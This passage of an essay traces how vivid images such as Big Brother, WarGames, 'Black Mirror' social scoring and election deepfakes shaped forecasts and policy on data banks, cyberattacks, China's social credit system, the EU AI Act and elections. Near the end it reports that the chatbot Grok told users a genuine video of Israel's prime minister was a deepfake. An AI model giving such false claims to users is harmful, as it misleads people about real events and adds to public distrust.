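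The broader prediction, that the government would collect and link records on everyone and misuse some of them, was correct but early. In 1967 the Census Bureau advised economists that matching most government records was impossible with the data and machines of the time, and that matching the rest would be very expensive. If Congress had approved the center, it would probably have fallen short of both Ruggles's hopes and Gallagher's fears for some years. The pooling of records on ordinary citizens that Sooknanan condemned came almost six decades after the hearings.

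Some of that delay was deliberate. Armer told the Senate in 1968 that the hearings had greatly reduced the center's political chances, and Congress stated in 1988 that its new rules on computer matching did not authorize "a national data bank". It is much harder to say whether these efforts prevented a dictatorship of dossiers, since heeding a warning can prevent what it predicts. The 1943 disclosures and the Supreme Court's reading of the 1996 law also show that a law passed for a different purpose can override legal protection against the state, so "averted so far" describes the central data bank better than "averted".

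This history only partly supports the claim about inflation. The image of Big Brother probably led newspapers and many citizens to exaggerate the danger from a single computer center in Washington relative to that from many connected ones. The evidence that it crowded out other fears is weaker, at least among the people closest to the subject. Baran, Armer, Miller and eventually Gallagher all described linked or private files within five years of the first hearing, and most of them also feared the state. Congress had access to their forecasts of this less dramatic danger well before the data brokers reached their present size.

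## Computer attacks: from WarGames to everyday cybercrime

People came to picture computer attacks through a new film, *WarGames*, which opened on June 3, 1983, whereas the opponents of the data bank had borrowed their image from a novel that was already 17 years old. The film's hero, a high-school student, uses his computer to dial one phone number after another until he reaches the machine that controls America's nuclear missiles and mistakes it for a video game.

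A second archetype appeared in 1991, when the security consultant Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise strike through computer networks that would cripple the country. Officials later preferred "cyber Pearl Harbor".

Only the Pearl Harbor comparison describes a centralized threat in the full sense, with an enemy who has a plan. The student in *WarGames* means no harm, and the danger comes from a weapons computer that someone left connected to a telephone line. Pearl Harbor was a real attack, but nobody had ever crippled a country through its computers, so people who used the comparison were describing an invented event.

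### Reagan's question

President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David the night after it opened. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, uses interviews and Reagan Library documents to reconstruct what followed. The next Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks with the Soviet Union, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

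Vessey could answer so quickly because a few specialists had worried about this for more than a decade. One was Willis Ware, who worked at RAND, as Baran and Armer did. In 1967 he wrote that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, anyone with the right skills could break in and take secret files. Ware had also helped design software for the real computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks. While writing *WarGames*, the screenwriters asked him whether the military closed its computers to public phone lines. Ware told them it was supposed to, but some officers wanted to work from home on weekends and left a port open.

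Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, had another reason for concern. He knew that the National Security Agency (NSA) had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he assumed that other countries could do the same to the United States.

The film therefore brought Reagan a real expert's warning that had not reached him in 16 years. He sensibly asked whether the plot could happen instead of treating it as evidence, the mistake Yudkowsky complained about with *The Terminator*. His staff answered from what they knew about real computers.

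Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a secret directive, NSDD-145, since published as the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). Its threat model is much better than the film's. It does not mention teenagers, and it says that foreign nations were already using the technology "extensively" for electronic spying and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. It also says that unclassified facts can reveal secrets when combined.

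The directive put the director of the NSA in charge of protecting government systems and gave the agency a role in advising private companies. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, did not want a spy agency to have that much power over civilian computers. His objection reflected a fear of Big Brother that was older than the fear of hackers. In 1987 Congress passed a law that overrode the directive.

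New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. An early draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), complicates that story a little. According to its CIA cover sheet, dated September 7, 1983, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29 and worked from a text that the NSA had prepared. The CIA officer who filled in the sheet thought adding computers significantly changed the policy's scope, and called the NSA's new role controversial.

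The officer did not mention *WarGames*. The dates fit Kaplan's account, in which Reagan's question started the work, but they also fit the possibility that the agency already wanted a broader policy and found the president unusually interested. Either way, the film probably affected the directive's timing more than its content.

### Teenagers and the first computer crime law

A House committee referred to *WarGames* when it argued for the first major federal law on computer crime, which Congress passed in 1984 (Berris, 2023, *Cybercrime and the Law*). The committee wrote that telephones and personal computers together made possible "a whole new dimension of criminal activity".

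Congress had been interested in the subject since at least the 1970s, however. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on an earlier bill, held in September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened. Then, in 1983, a group of Milwaukee teenagers made the film's plot seem real. They called themselves the 414s, after their telephone area code, and broke into several computers, including one at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York. *Attacks on computers*, a summary from the Los Alamos laboratory, counts six computer crime bills introduced in the House that year. Nobody can now separate the film's effect from that of the 414s.

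Ware and one of the 414s testified that autumn to a subcommittee of the House Committee on Science and Technology. The subcommittee's report, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), found that the media consistently focused on hackers and other outsiders, while the greatest threat came from employees who had permission to use the computers. The subcommittee didn't have reliable statistics to prove this, and complained that the lack of them led people to misunderstand the problem. Banks in particular disliked reporting losses because they didn't want to look unsound. When the American Bar Association surveyed companies and agencies in 1984, it could only place their losses from computer crime between $145 million and $730 million a year.

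Less than a year after *WarGames* opened, legislators had noticed that the teenage hacker was getting too much attention and had said what they thought people were neglecting.

### Waiting for Pearl Harbor

The second archetype lasted much longer. During the 1990s a presidential commission studied the vulnerability of power, water and telephone systems, and journalists collected incidents that seemed to foreshadow a larger attack. *War in Cyberspace*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in January 1998, describes several. A disgruntled employee had disabled a California refinery's emergency alert system, so the refinery could not warn its neighbors of a toxic leak. A Swedish hacker had jammed emergency telephone lines in Miami, and a court fined him the equivalent of $345. Both incidents exposed real weaknesses, but neither attacker resembled an enemy military.

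The critic George Smith answered the same year in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He thought the government's evidence was shaky and observed that the menacing scenarios had not happened.

*Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traces the analogy from 1991 until just before Russia's interference in the 2016 American election. Throughout those 25 years, it almost always referred to catastrophic physical damage from an attack on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and Lawson and Middleton remark that the attack was always supposedly "just around the corner". Government officials did most to spread the analogy, though they were often vague about who would attack and offered little evidence. News media passed on their claims without much criticism.

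Lawson and Middleton went further in C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), arguing that constant worry about this scenario had made it harder for the United States to see actual threats. In 2016 Russian intelligence officers stole emails from Democratic Party officials and had them published. One important theft began with a fake security alert that persuaded the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign to give away his password. Lawson and Middleton quote James Lewis, a security analyst in Washington, who said that by concentrating on infrastructure the country had built "a cyber Maginot Line" that its opponents could easily go around.

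The evidence for this crowding-out claim is mostly expert opinion in hindsight. Nobody has shown that officials would have protected party emails if they had worried less about power stations. Some of the most influential people had also made the better forecast. In February 2015 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that a "cyber Armageddon" was unlikely. He expected a continuing series of low- to moderate-level attacks from many sources, whose costs would add up, which is close to a definition of diffuse harm. Even Schwartau does not fit the theory well. *Winn Schwartau*, a profile in the Journal of Information Warfare, credits him with foreseeing massive identity theft and online espionage as well as the electronic Pearl Harbor, though such a profile is unlikely to list failed predictions.

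Officials may also have repeated the analogy for reasons that had little to do with what they expected. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* describes advocates of better security who were frustrated that nobody listened and believed exaggeration and fear would persuade people better than a sober discussion of strategy. Warnings meant to win funding are poor evidence of how likely the speaker thought an attack was. In a University of Georgia dissertation, Reid offers an explanation for the fear of cyber conflict that doesn't depend on a vivid image. Reid argues that states find it hard to tell whether an intruder in their networks is preparing an attack or only defending itself, and that the widespread belief that attackers have the advantage makes cyber weapons look more decisive than they have been. Reid compares this with early ideas about air power, another new technology whose effects in war people had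 to imagine.

Thomas Rid, a scholar of war then at King's College London, made the best-known argument against the archetype in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012). He borrowed the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's idea that an act of war is violent, is a means to an end, and has a political purpose. No computer attack on record met all three conditions, and Rid thought it highly unlikely that one would. He classified the political attacks that do occur as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which are much older than computers.

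His colleague John Stone replied that an act of war need not kill anyone, and that wrecking an enemy's machinery can count as force. Much of their disagreement is about what "war" means. An attack that closed every bank in a country for a month without hurting anyone might not be war by Rid's definition, but it would still be a catastrophe. Rid's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt the military comparison than to expect small losses.

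### What attackers did

Most of the internet crime losses that Americans now report to the FBI come from fraud. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) puts total reported losses at $10.3 billion for 2022 and nearly $21 billion for 2025, and the experts it surveyed expect further increases. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, fraud accounted for more than $17.7 billion of the 2025 total, or about 85%, across roughly 453,000 complaints, an average of about $39,000 each.

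Investment fraud costs victims the most. A typical scheme starts with a friendly message from a stranger, who recommends a trading website some weeks later. The site is fake and shows large profits, so victims keep sending money until they try to withdraw some. Each case ruins one household and would not make the national news. The harm is spread across many households, although every fraud is deliberate and criminal businesses run many of them.

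These figures are rough, because many victims never file a complaint and part of the increase may come from better reporting and inflation. They also understate ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The National CIO Review's *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025* mentions only a little over 3,600 ransomware complaints, and the FBI's loss figures for these attacks leave out lost business and the cost of repairs.

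The House subcommittee of 1984 was right to doubt the teenage hacker, but its own forecast has not held up well either. Most of these frauds need neither a break-in nor a dishonest employee, because someone authorized to move the money is tricked into moving it. The 1984 law punishes unauthorized access, so it often does not apply, but Berris points out that prosecutors can use the federal wire fraud statute. Congress had passed that statute in 1952, so the gap in the 1984 law, which was shaped partly by *WarGames*, did not leave these victims without protection.

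Ransomware has come closer to the Pearl Harbor scenario, although the criminals who use it usually want only money. In May 2021 a criminal business attacked the Colonial Pipeline Company, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution and paid a ransom of more than $4 million. Some filling stations ran out of gasoline, and the attack on critical infrastructure disrupted daily life across several states. The attackers said afterwards that they had not wanted to cause problems for society.

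Computer espionage has mostly been quiet, because spies want to avoid notice. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden a back door in updates to network software from the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the spies used the back door to enter at least nine federal agencies without causing physical damage.

Large attacks matter as well as small crimes. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian tax software. The program scrambled the contents of computers and displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not bring the files back. It spread through companies with offices in Ukraine to their networks elsewhere, and stopped work at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Americans reported to the FBI about $1.4 billion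 in cybercrime losses that year. The two sums measure different things, but a forecaster who thought only about everyday fraud would have missed the most expensive computer attack of its time.

NotPetya also doesn't fit neatly into either category. It had a single author with an aim, like any centralized threat, but much of the harm was emergent. That harm fell on foreign companies that were probably not the target, because so many firms depended on the same software and on networks with few internal barriers.

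In a more recent and even larger theft from a single victim, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, on about October 29, 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the thieves spent days swapping the money between currencies in thousands of apparently automated transactions to hide its origin. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group. American agencies have repeatedly warned that such thefts help pay for North Korea's weapons programs, according to Radcliffe (2026) in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Binance said it was covering the losses with company funds, The New Indian Express reported in *FBI accuses North Korea of stealing over $6 billion* (2026).

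This one theft was worth about 30% of the losses the FBI recorded for 2025. Like the Pearl Harbor archetype, it was a surprise attack by a hostile state on a single important target. But the attackers wanted money, and they had no reason to destroy the financial system in which they planned to spend it.

### Improbable, deterred or still to come

Nobody has yet carried out the attack that Schwartau described, and there are several possible reasons.

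Causing a national blackout by hacking may be very hard. In December 2015 hackers working for Russia cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. They had spent months preparing, but the electricity companies restored service within hours by sending workers to operate the switches by hand. To black out a whole country, attackers would have to succeed against many different systems at once and then keep engineers from repairing them. A state already at war also has simpler methods. When Russia set out to destroy Ukraine's power grid in late 2022, it relied mainly on missiles and drones.

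Deterrence may have helped as well. The few governments that could attempt such an attack would risk military retaliation, and the United States said in 2011 that it might respond to a computer attack with force. Terrorists may care less about retaliation, but they have not shown the necessary skill. Warnings may also have prevented some attacks by prompting better defenses. American regulators approved mandatory security standards for the power grid in 2008, after years of alarming scenarios. There is no good way to measure how much any of these factors contributed.

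The attack could also still come. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers wanted to be able to cause disruption in a crisis or war. Deterrence is weakest at such times. Japan's leaders attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, although the United States was stronger, because they thought they were running out of alternatives.

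The long wait is evidence against a high yearly probability of a crippling attack on the United States. If the chance had been 10% in each year from 1991 to 2025, independently of the other years, the chance of 35 years without an attack would have been 0.90³⁵, or about 2.5%. Anyone who believed throughout that period that an attack was imminent was very probably wrong. At 2% a year, however, the chance of 35 years without an attack is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, so the record gives no reason to reject that figure. A 2% yearly chance would still mean a chance of about 18% over the next decade.

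The annual chance has surely varied. A war over Taiwan would raise it, and so might AI agents that can carry out attacks themselves. But the calculation shows how little we can learn about the risk of a rare event from 35 years without one. Officials who kept announcing an imminent Pearl Harbor overestimated the risk, but a forecaster who responded by putting it at zero would also be wrong, and we couldn't detect that error from the same 35 years.

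## China's social credit system and Europe's ban on social scoring

China's social credit system was real, unlike the electronic Pearl Harbor that officials had warned of, but journalists who wrote about it in the late 2010s got much of it wrong. The usual account was that the government would use AI to watch all 1.4 billion citizens, give each a single score based on everything they did, and punish those whose scores fell.

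Many reports compared this system to "Nosedive", a 2016 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. Its characters rate one another out of five stars after every encounter, and their averages determine which homes and flights they can get. Jefferson (2018), in *No, China isn't Black Mirror*, collected headlines such as "Black Mirror is coming true in China". The comparison was poor even on the reporters' own account of China, which put the state in charge of the system, because the low ratings in "Nosedive" come from other people. Jefferson was worried about the power of the state and of companies in China.

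The forecast also had a date, 2020. In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)*. According to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by the German think tank MERICS, foreign coverage often gave the impression that one integrated system would start working in 2020. No such system appeared, and MERICS found that an all-encompassing score had never been part of the plan.

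### What China built

The project grew out of problems with lending and trade. In the 1990s many Chinese people and small firms had no borrowing history, so banks could not tell who would repay a loan. Counterfeit goods and unpaid business debts were also common. The system's name misleads English speakers. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* explains that officials replaced "national" with "social" in 2002 to signal that society would build the system, and that the word did not refer to how people treat one another. Officials later widened the aim from lending to enforcing all kinds of laws, mainly against companies. Schaefer (2020), in *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, told a US congressional commission that the corporate part was a new way of regulating markets.

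Blacklists are the most powerful part of the system, and they don't involve a score. A court or agency lists a person or company for breaking a particular law, and other agencies then add their own penalties. The Supreme People's Court keeps the best-known list, which names about nine million people who have not obeyed court judgments. They cannot buy tickets for planes or high-speed trains. In 2016 a lawyer named Li Xiaolin discovered at the ticket counter that he was on a blacklist. A court had ordered him to apologize and had judged his apology insincere. The penalties can be far out of proportion to the offense. The court listed some companies for failing to pay a fine of 500 yuan, about $70, and their executives could no longer fly or leave the country.

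Local pilots came closer to the popular image of social credit. Rongcheng, a small city in Shandong province, gave each resident 1,000 points, then deducted points for traffic violations and added them for volunteering or giving to charity. In experiments like this, volunteers did the scoring without AI. In 2019 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ruled that cities could use points to reward people but not to punish them. Late in 2020 the central government also restricted blacklisting to severe violations. Most of the experiments then ended, and Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody there cared about collecting points any more.

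The part that most resembled the reported AI system was a commercial product. Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched Sesame Credit in 2015 to score customers who had no credit history by analyzing what they bought and did online. One executive suggested that people who buy diapers are probably responsible and people who play video games are probably lazy. The scores of a customer's friends made up 5% of the total. Customers chose whether to join, and a low score could not put anyone on a government blacklist. In 2017 the central bank refused Sesame Credit a license, partly because Alibaba's businesses wanted to lend and sell to the same people they were scoring. Sesame Credit had something in common with American data brokers, but *Social Credit in China*, from CHRGJ, a human rights center at New York University, points out that many foreign reports treated it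 as part of the government's system.

The government's system was far too disorganized to do what the reports described. MERICS counted 47 institutions that helped shape it, and found that agencies shared only 10 to 25% of the records on various industry blacklists with the central databases. When researchers asked local officials in 2019 what social credit was, one said he could not figure it out and asked whether the researchers could tell him.

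A disorganized system can still do harm. Authorities in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that taught in Mandarin. During the pandemic, some cities blacklisted people who refused to wear masks or take tests. Defenders say the system merely enforces existing laws, but CHRGJ replies that this is little comfort in a country where people can be arrested for protesting their working conditions.

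### Where the system stands in 2026

China is still building the system, mostly for businesses. In March 2025 China's State Council and the Communist Party's leadership published 23 measures that called for uniform rules covering every type of entity. The planning agency admitted at the time that the rules were inconsistent and that agencies were not sharing enough information. The agency had published a draft national social credit law in 2022, but the law had still not been enacted as of January 2026, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature.

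On April 2, 2026, the State Council's office released a plan for a unified evaluation of companies' credit, the law firm CMS reports. New rules on how companies can have negative records removed had taken effect the day before. In July the financial regulator announced that from October it would blacklist severe violators for three years, according to Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026). The number of individuals on the court's list fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade, according to figures in the state-run Beijing Review.

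China is now working toward a unified grade for companies, so specialists who corrected the myth by stressing how fragmented the system is should expect their description to go out of date. Nothing similar is under way for citizens.

### How the image reached European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, including social scoring. The idea of a ban goes back at least to 2019, when an expert group advising the European Commission warned against "normative citizen scoring", meaning a general assessment of someone's moral character that affects every part of life. The Commission's draft of April 2021 proposed to stop public authorities from using AI to score people's "trustworthiness".

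There is good evidence that the drafters had China in mind. Vincent Brussee, a researcher at MERICS who later wrote a book on social credit, thought the Commission "appeared inspired by Western depictions" of the Chinese system. In *China's digital paradox*, he added that the system ran almost entirely on people and simple digital tools. The European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body, cited Chinese practice when it asked for a stricter ban. Genicot's *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* quotes Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the EU's internal market, as saying of social scoring in June 2023 that "China uses it to control individuals" and that the Commission was proposing to ban it in Europe.

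The Act does not mention China, and its final wording is less like the popular image of China's system than the draft was. Data protection authorities had recommended that the ban cover private organizations too. The EU's member governments agreed in November 2022 and the European Parliament in 2023. American senators, by contrast, had removed most private organizations from their privacy bill in 1974. EU lawmakers also dropped the word "trustworthiness" from the draft. They may have realized that companies' scores can do similar damage, or that the Chinese system was not what they had thought.

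### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(c) applies when an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behavior or personal characteristics, and the resulting score leads to worse treatment. That treatment must also happen in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

The ban took effect on February 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* appeared the same month. They do not bind courts, but they give examples of how the Commission would apply the ban to ordinary scoring:

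| Field | Prohibited | Allowed, if lawful and proportionate |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Deciding on a housing loan from unrelated personal characteristics | Judging a borrower by income, expenses and debts |
| Insurance | Pricing life insurance from unrelated spending data obtained from a bank | Charging drivers more when a device in the car records dangerous driving |
| Welfare | Estimating fraud risk from a spouse's nationality or behavior on social media | Checking for fraud with lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit |

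Two other examples are much closer to the popular picture of China. In one, a city's AI system rates some residents as untrustworthy, partly for returning library books late or volunteering too little, and the city withdraws their benefits. In the other, a government rates its citizens on their friendships, shopping, online activity and bills.

The ban would not cover most of what China built. The guidelines in principle exclude scores for companies, and the Act applies only to AI systems, so it would not cover a blacklist that officials fill in by hand or points that volunteers add up. A European version of Sesame Credit would be more likely to fall under the ban, particularly if a landlord used its scores to turn away tenants.

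Nobody has tested these limits yet. Regulators gained the power to enforce the ban in August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that none had announced any action under it. The relevant court rulings so far rest on data protection law. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who could not get a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA told her that the score was 85.96% but would not explain in detail how it had calculated it. The court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision, which the law restricts, if lenders rely on the score heavily. In a later case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to a meaningful explanation of the procedure behind such a score.

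### A bad example and a broad rule

Arguably, Europe banned something that did not exist and wrote a vague law as a result. Almost anything people do with others could count as social behavior. If a ride-hailing app uses AI to give the best jobs to its highest-scoring drivers, the others get worse ones, and it is unclear whether this counts as unfavorable treatment. The guidelines repeatedly call for a case-by-case assessment of such questions, which does not help a company that wants to know in advance whether its product is legal.

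Genicot defends the opposite reading, that a badly chosen example produced a useful rule. He thinks the definition is so broad that it could cover nearly any AI-based score of an individual, and that whether a score is prohibited depends on its use. A credit score may be lawful for a bank deciding on a loan but unlawful for an employer rejecting an applicant. He also notes that the ban has no exceptions, unlike the older European restriction on automated decisions, which allows such decisions with, for example, the person's explicit consent. The Commission adopted some of his analysis in its guidelines after he shared a draft with the officials writing them. But the guidelines also exclude much everyday scoring from the ban, so the ban's practical value will depend on the courts.

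Genicot's reading fits the final text better, but the Chinese example deserves only limited credit. Europeans had objected to less visible scoring decades earlier. In the 1970s, France's health ministry used a system called GAMIN to identify at-risk children from their medical certificates and facts such as their parents' occupations. It flagged children from poor families more often, and the resulting criticism helped persuade France to restrict automated decisions in 1978. The EU later adopted a similar rule. Thinking about China did not make European lawmakers overlook ordinary scoring, since the AI Act also has separate requirements for AI that scores borrowers, job applicants and people claiming benefits.

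The image did inflate estimates of what China had built, and the misunderstanding has lasted. A page from the Rotterdam School of Management still presents China's "nationwide system" as the best-known of the social credit systems that affect more than a billion people. The writer then warns about insurers who use social media data to set premiums. In this case, at least, the exaggerated example introduced a less dramatic one. CHRGJ cites the legal scholar Jeremy Daum for the opposite concern, that the myth makes similar practices in the West seem acceptable by comparison, but no one has measured either effect.

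### China's actual surveillance

China does conduct mass surveillance through programs other than social credit. Project Sharp Eyes aims to cover key public spaces in Chinese cities completely with video cameras. In Xinjiang, police have used a data platform to combine information from checkpoints, cameras and phones, and to pick out people for questioning or detention, most of them Uyghurs and other Muslims. MERICS found that security programs like these had advanced faster than social credit and with far fewer limits. People who feared an Orwellian state in China were right, but social credit was the wrong example.

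Brussee argues that attention to the imaginary score obscures this more invasive surveillance. That concern has some practical relevance, because the European guidelines exempt police who use AI to score people's behavior across many parts of life, provided the data is relevant to fighting crime and the treatment is lawful and proportionate. Other parts of Article 5 restrict live facial recognition in public places and predictions of who will commit a crime. Those provisions address the kind of surveillance China's police carry out more than the ban on social scoring does.

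## Deepfakes: fears for elections, and the harms that followed

A deepfake is a video, image or recording in which AI makes a real person seem to say or do something they never did. The name comes from a Reddit user who opened a forum in November 2017 for videos that put famous women's faces into pornography. Within months, experts were warning that a hostile government or a ruthless campaign could change an election result by releasing one forged video just before the vote, or use one to start a riot or a war. Unlike China's all-encompassing score, this technology existed and was improving quickly.

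### One forged video before the vote

In *Deep Fakes*, first posted in 2018, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) imagined a fake video of a candidate making an inflammatory statement, released the day before an election. Because voters choose within a short period and cannot take their choice back, an attacker needs to release the fake early enough for it to spread but too late for the victim to disprove it. They thought that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". They also imagined faked remarks by an Israeli official setting off riots in neighboring countries, and faked crimes by American soldiers provoking an attack on real soldiers.

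Chesney and Citron noted that screenwriters were already using such plots, in episodes of the television dramas *Homeland* and *The Good Fight*. But their argument relied more on the 2017 hack of Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in France. Russian hackers stole campaign documents, altered some and published them shortly before the vote. The operation failed, partly because the hackers were careless and left Macron's team time to respond. Chesney and Citron reasoned that a better forgery with better timing might have worked. The television episodes also appeared only months before their article, so fiction probably influenced this forecast less than it influenced fears of Big Brother.

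Other warnings varied in strength. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report from the Amsterdam security company Deeptrace, quoted Paul Scharre, the defense analyst who was struck by the influence of the *Terminator* films. He thought it was only a matter of time before someone used deepfakes "in an attempt to manipulate elections". He was right, though he had predicted only an attempt, not that it would succeed. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and warned that AI was making it worse. CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024) collected examples of press alarm, including an Associated Press analysis in which AI was described as something that could "perhaps threaten democracy itself".

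None of these statements included a probability or resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. Chesney and Citron's "sooner or later" has no deadline, so no number of elections undisturbed by deepfakes could prove them wrong.

### What happened in elections

Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023 came closest to the predicted scenario. Two days beforehand, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss buying votes. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording changed the result.

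In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database from the 2024 elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, including parodies, chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, and a California candidate with laryngitis who openly used a copy of his own voice. Another four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 cases of political deception.

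For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake could have been made without AI for at most a few hundred dollars, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor. In India, someone cut the word "not" out of a real speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. In a separate count of false stories about the American election, such "cheap fakes" outnumbered AI-generated ones seven to one. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that misinformation depends mostly on demand. People accept crude fakes that support what they already believe, and even excellent fakes rarely persuade people who disagree.

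The review's database would not include forgeries that nobody detected, and a fake that could have been made cheaply without AI may still have had an effect. But Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before these elections that AI would not cause a flood of effective misinformation, so their conclusion was not just hindsight.

In the most famous American case of 2024, a phone call used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reported that a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine. Nobody repeated the trick in that election, and the fine may have prevented some harm by discouraging imitators.

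An incident in October 2025 matched the 2018 plot almost exactly. Two days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news broadcast announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. Connolly won easily. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a regular review of new entries in the AI Incident Database, lists the case. Before Bulgaria's 2026 election, by contrast, a network of fake Facebook profiles with AI-generated faces reportedly boosted one party's posts without any single striking forgery.

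*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of people who make political content with AI, found that influencers and consultants mostly made their use of AI obvious or used it to promote their own side. They wanted to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Journalists and fact-checkers had expected hidden attacks to be more common.

American campaigns greatly increased their use of AI for the November 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by early September. Republican candidates and their supporters paid for 80% of these ads, and 69% did not disclose their use of AI. By October the project had found 220 such ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).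 These totals miss some AI ads, because AI is often hard to detect, and they include ads that are not deepfakes.

One of the best-known ads came from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee. It showed an artificial James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading aloud posts that the real Talarico had written years earlier, according to the Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. The words "AI-generated" appeared in small letters in a corner. Two weeks before the vote, Solender (2026) wrote on the news site Axios, in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, that the fear had become real.

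Talarico won, and Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported heavy Republican losses despite the ads. This is weak evidence about the ads' effect, since Talarico might have won by more without them and Republicans could have lost for many other reasons. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, summarize a meeting of researchers held days before the vote and write that fundamental questions about how effective the technology is remain open.

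The elections since 2023 make it unlikely that deepfakes have a large, obvious effect on voting. A small effect is still possible, and it could change the result of a very close race. In 2000, a margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the American presidency, and no study could detect a deepfake's effect on so few voters.

Foreign governments did use AI in 2026, but less dramatically than forecast. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them.

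### Distrust and the liar's dividend

Perhaps deepfakes do their damage by making people doubt everything they see, without changing an election's result. Chesney and Citron called one form of this the liar's dividend. Once people know that anyone can forge a video, a politician can more easily dismiss a real recording as fake.

President Ali Bongo of Gabon had been out of public view for months when his government released a video of him at New Year 2019. He looked strange, and a rival politician declared the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong with the president. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation, according to Ajder and colleagues, and the government said that Bongo had suffered a stroke. So one of the clearest links between deepfakes and an armed conflict involved a video that was apparently real.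 But Gabonese people already had good reasons to distrust official statements about Bongo's health, and the soldiers might have acted anyway.

The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians regained some support by calling a scandal false when participants had read a text report of it, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before convincing fakes were common, so a video may now be easier to deny.

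Chatbots can add to the confusion. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 records that in March 2026 the chatbot Grok reportedly told users that a genuine video of Israel's prime minister, which showed he was alive, was a deepfake. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that most of the chatbots they tested could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had generated the material themselves.

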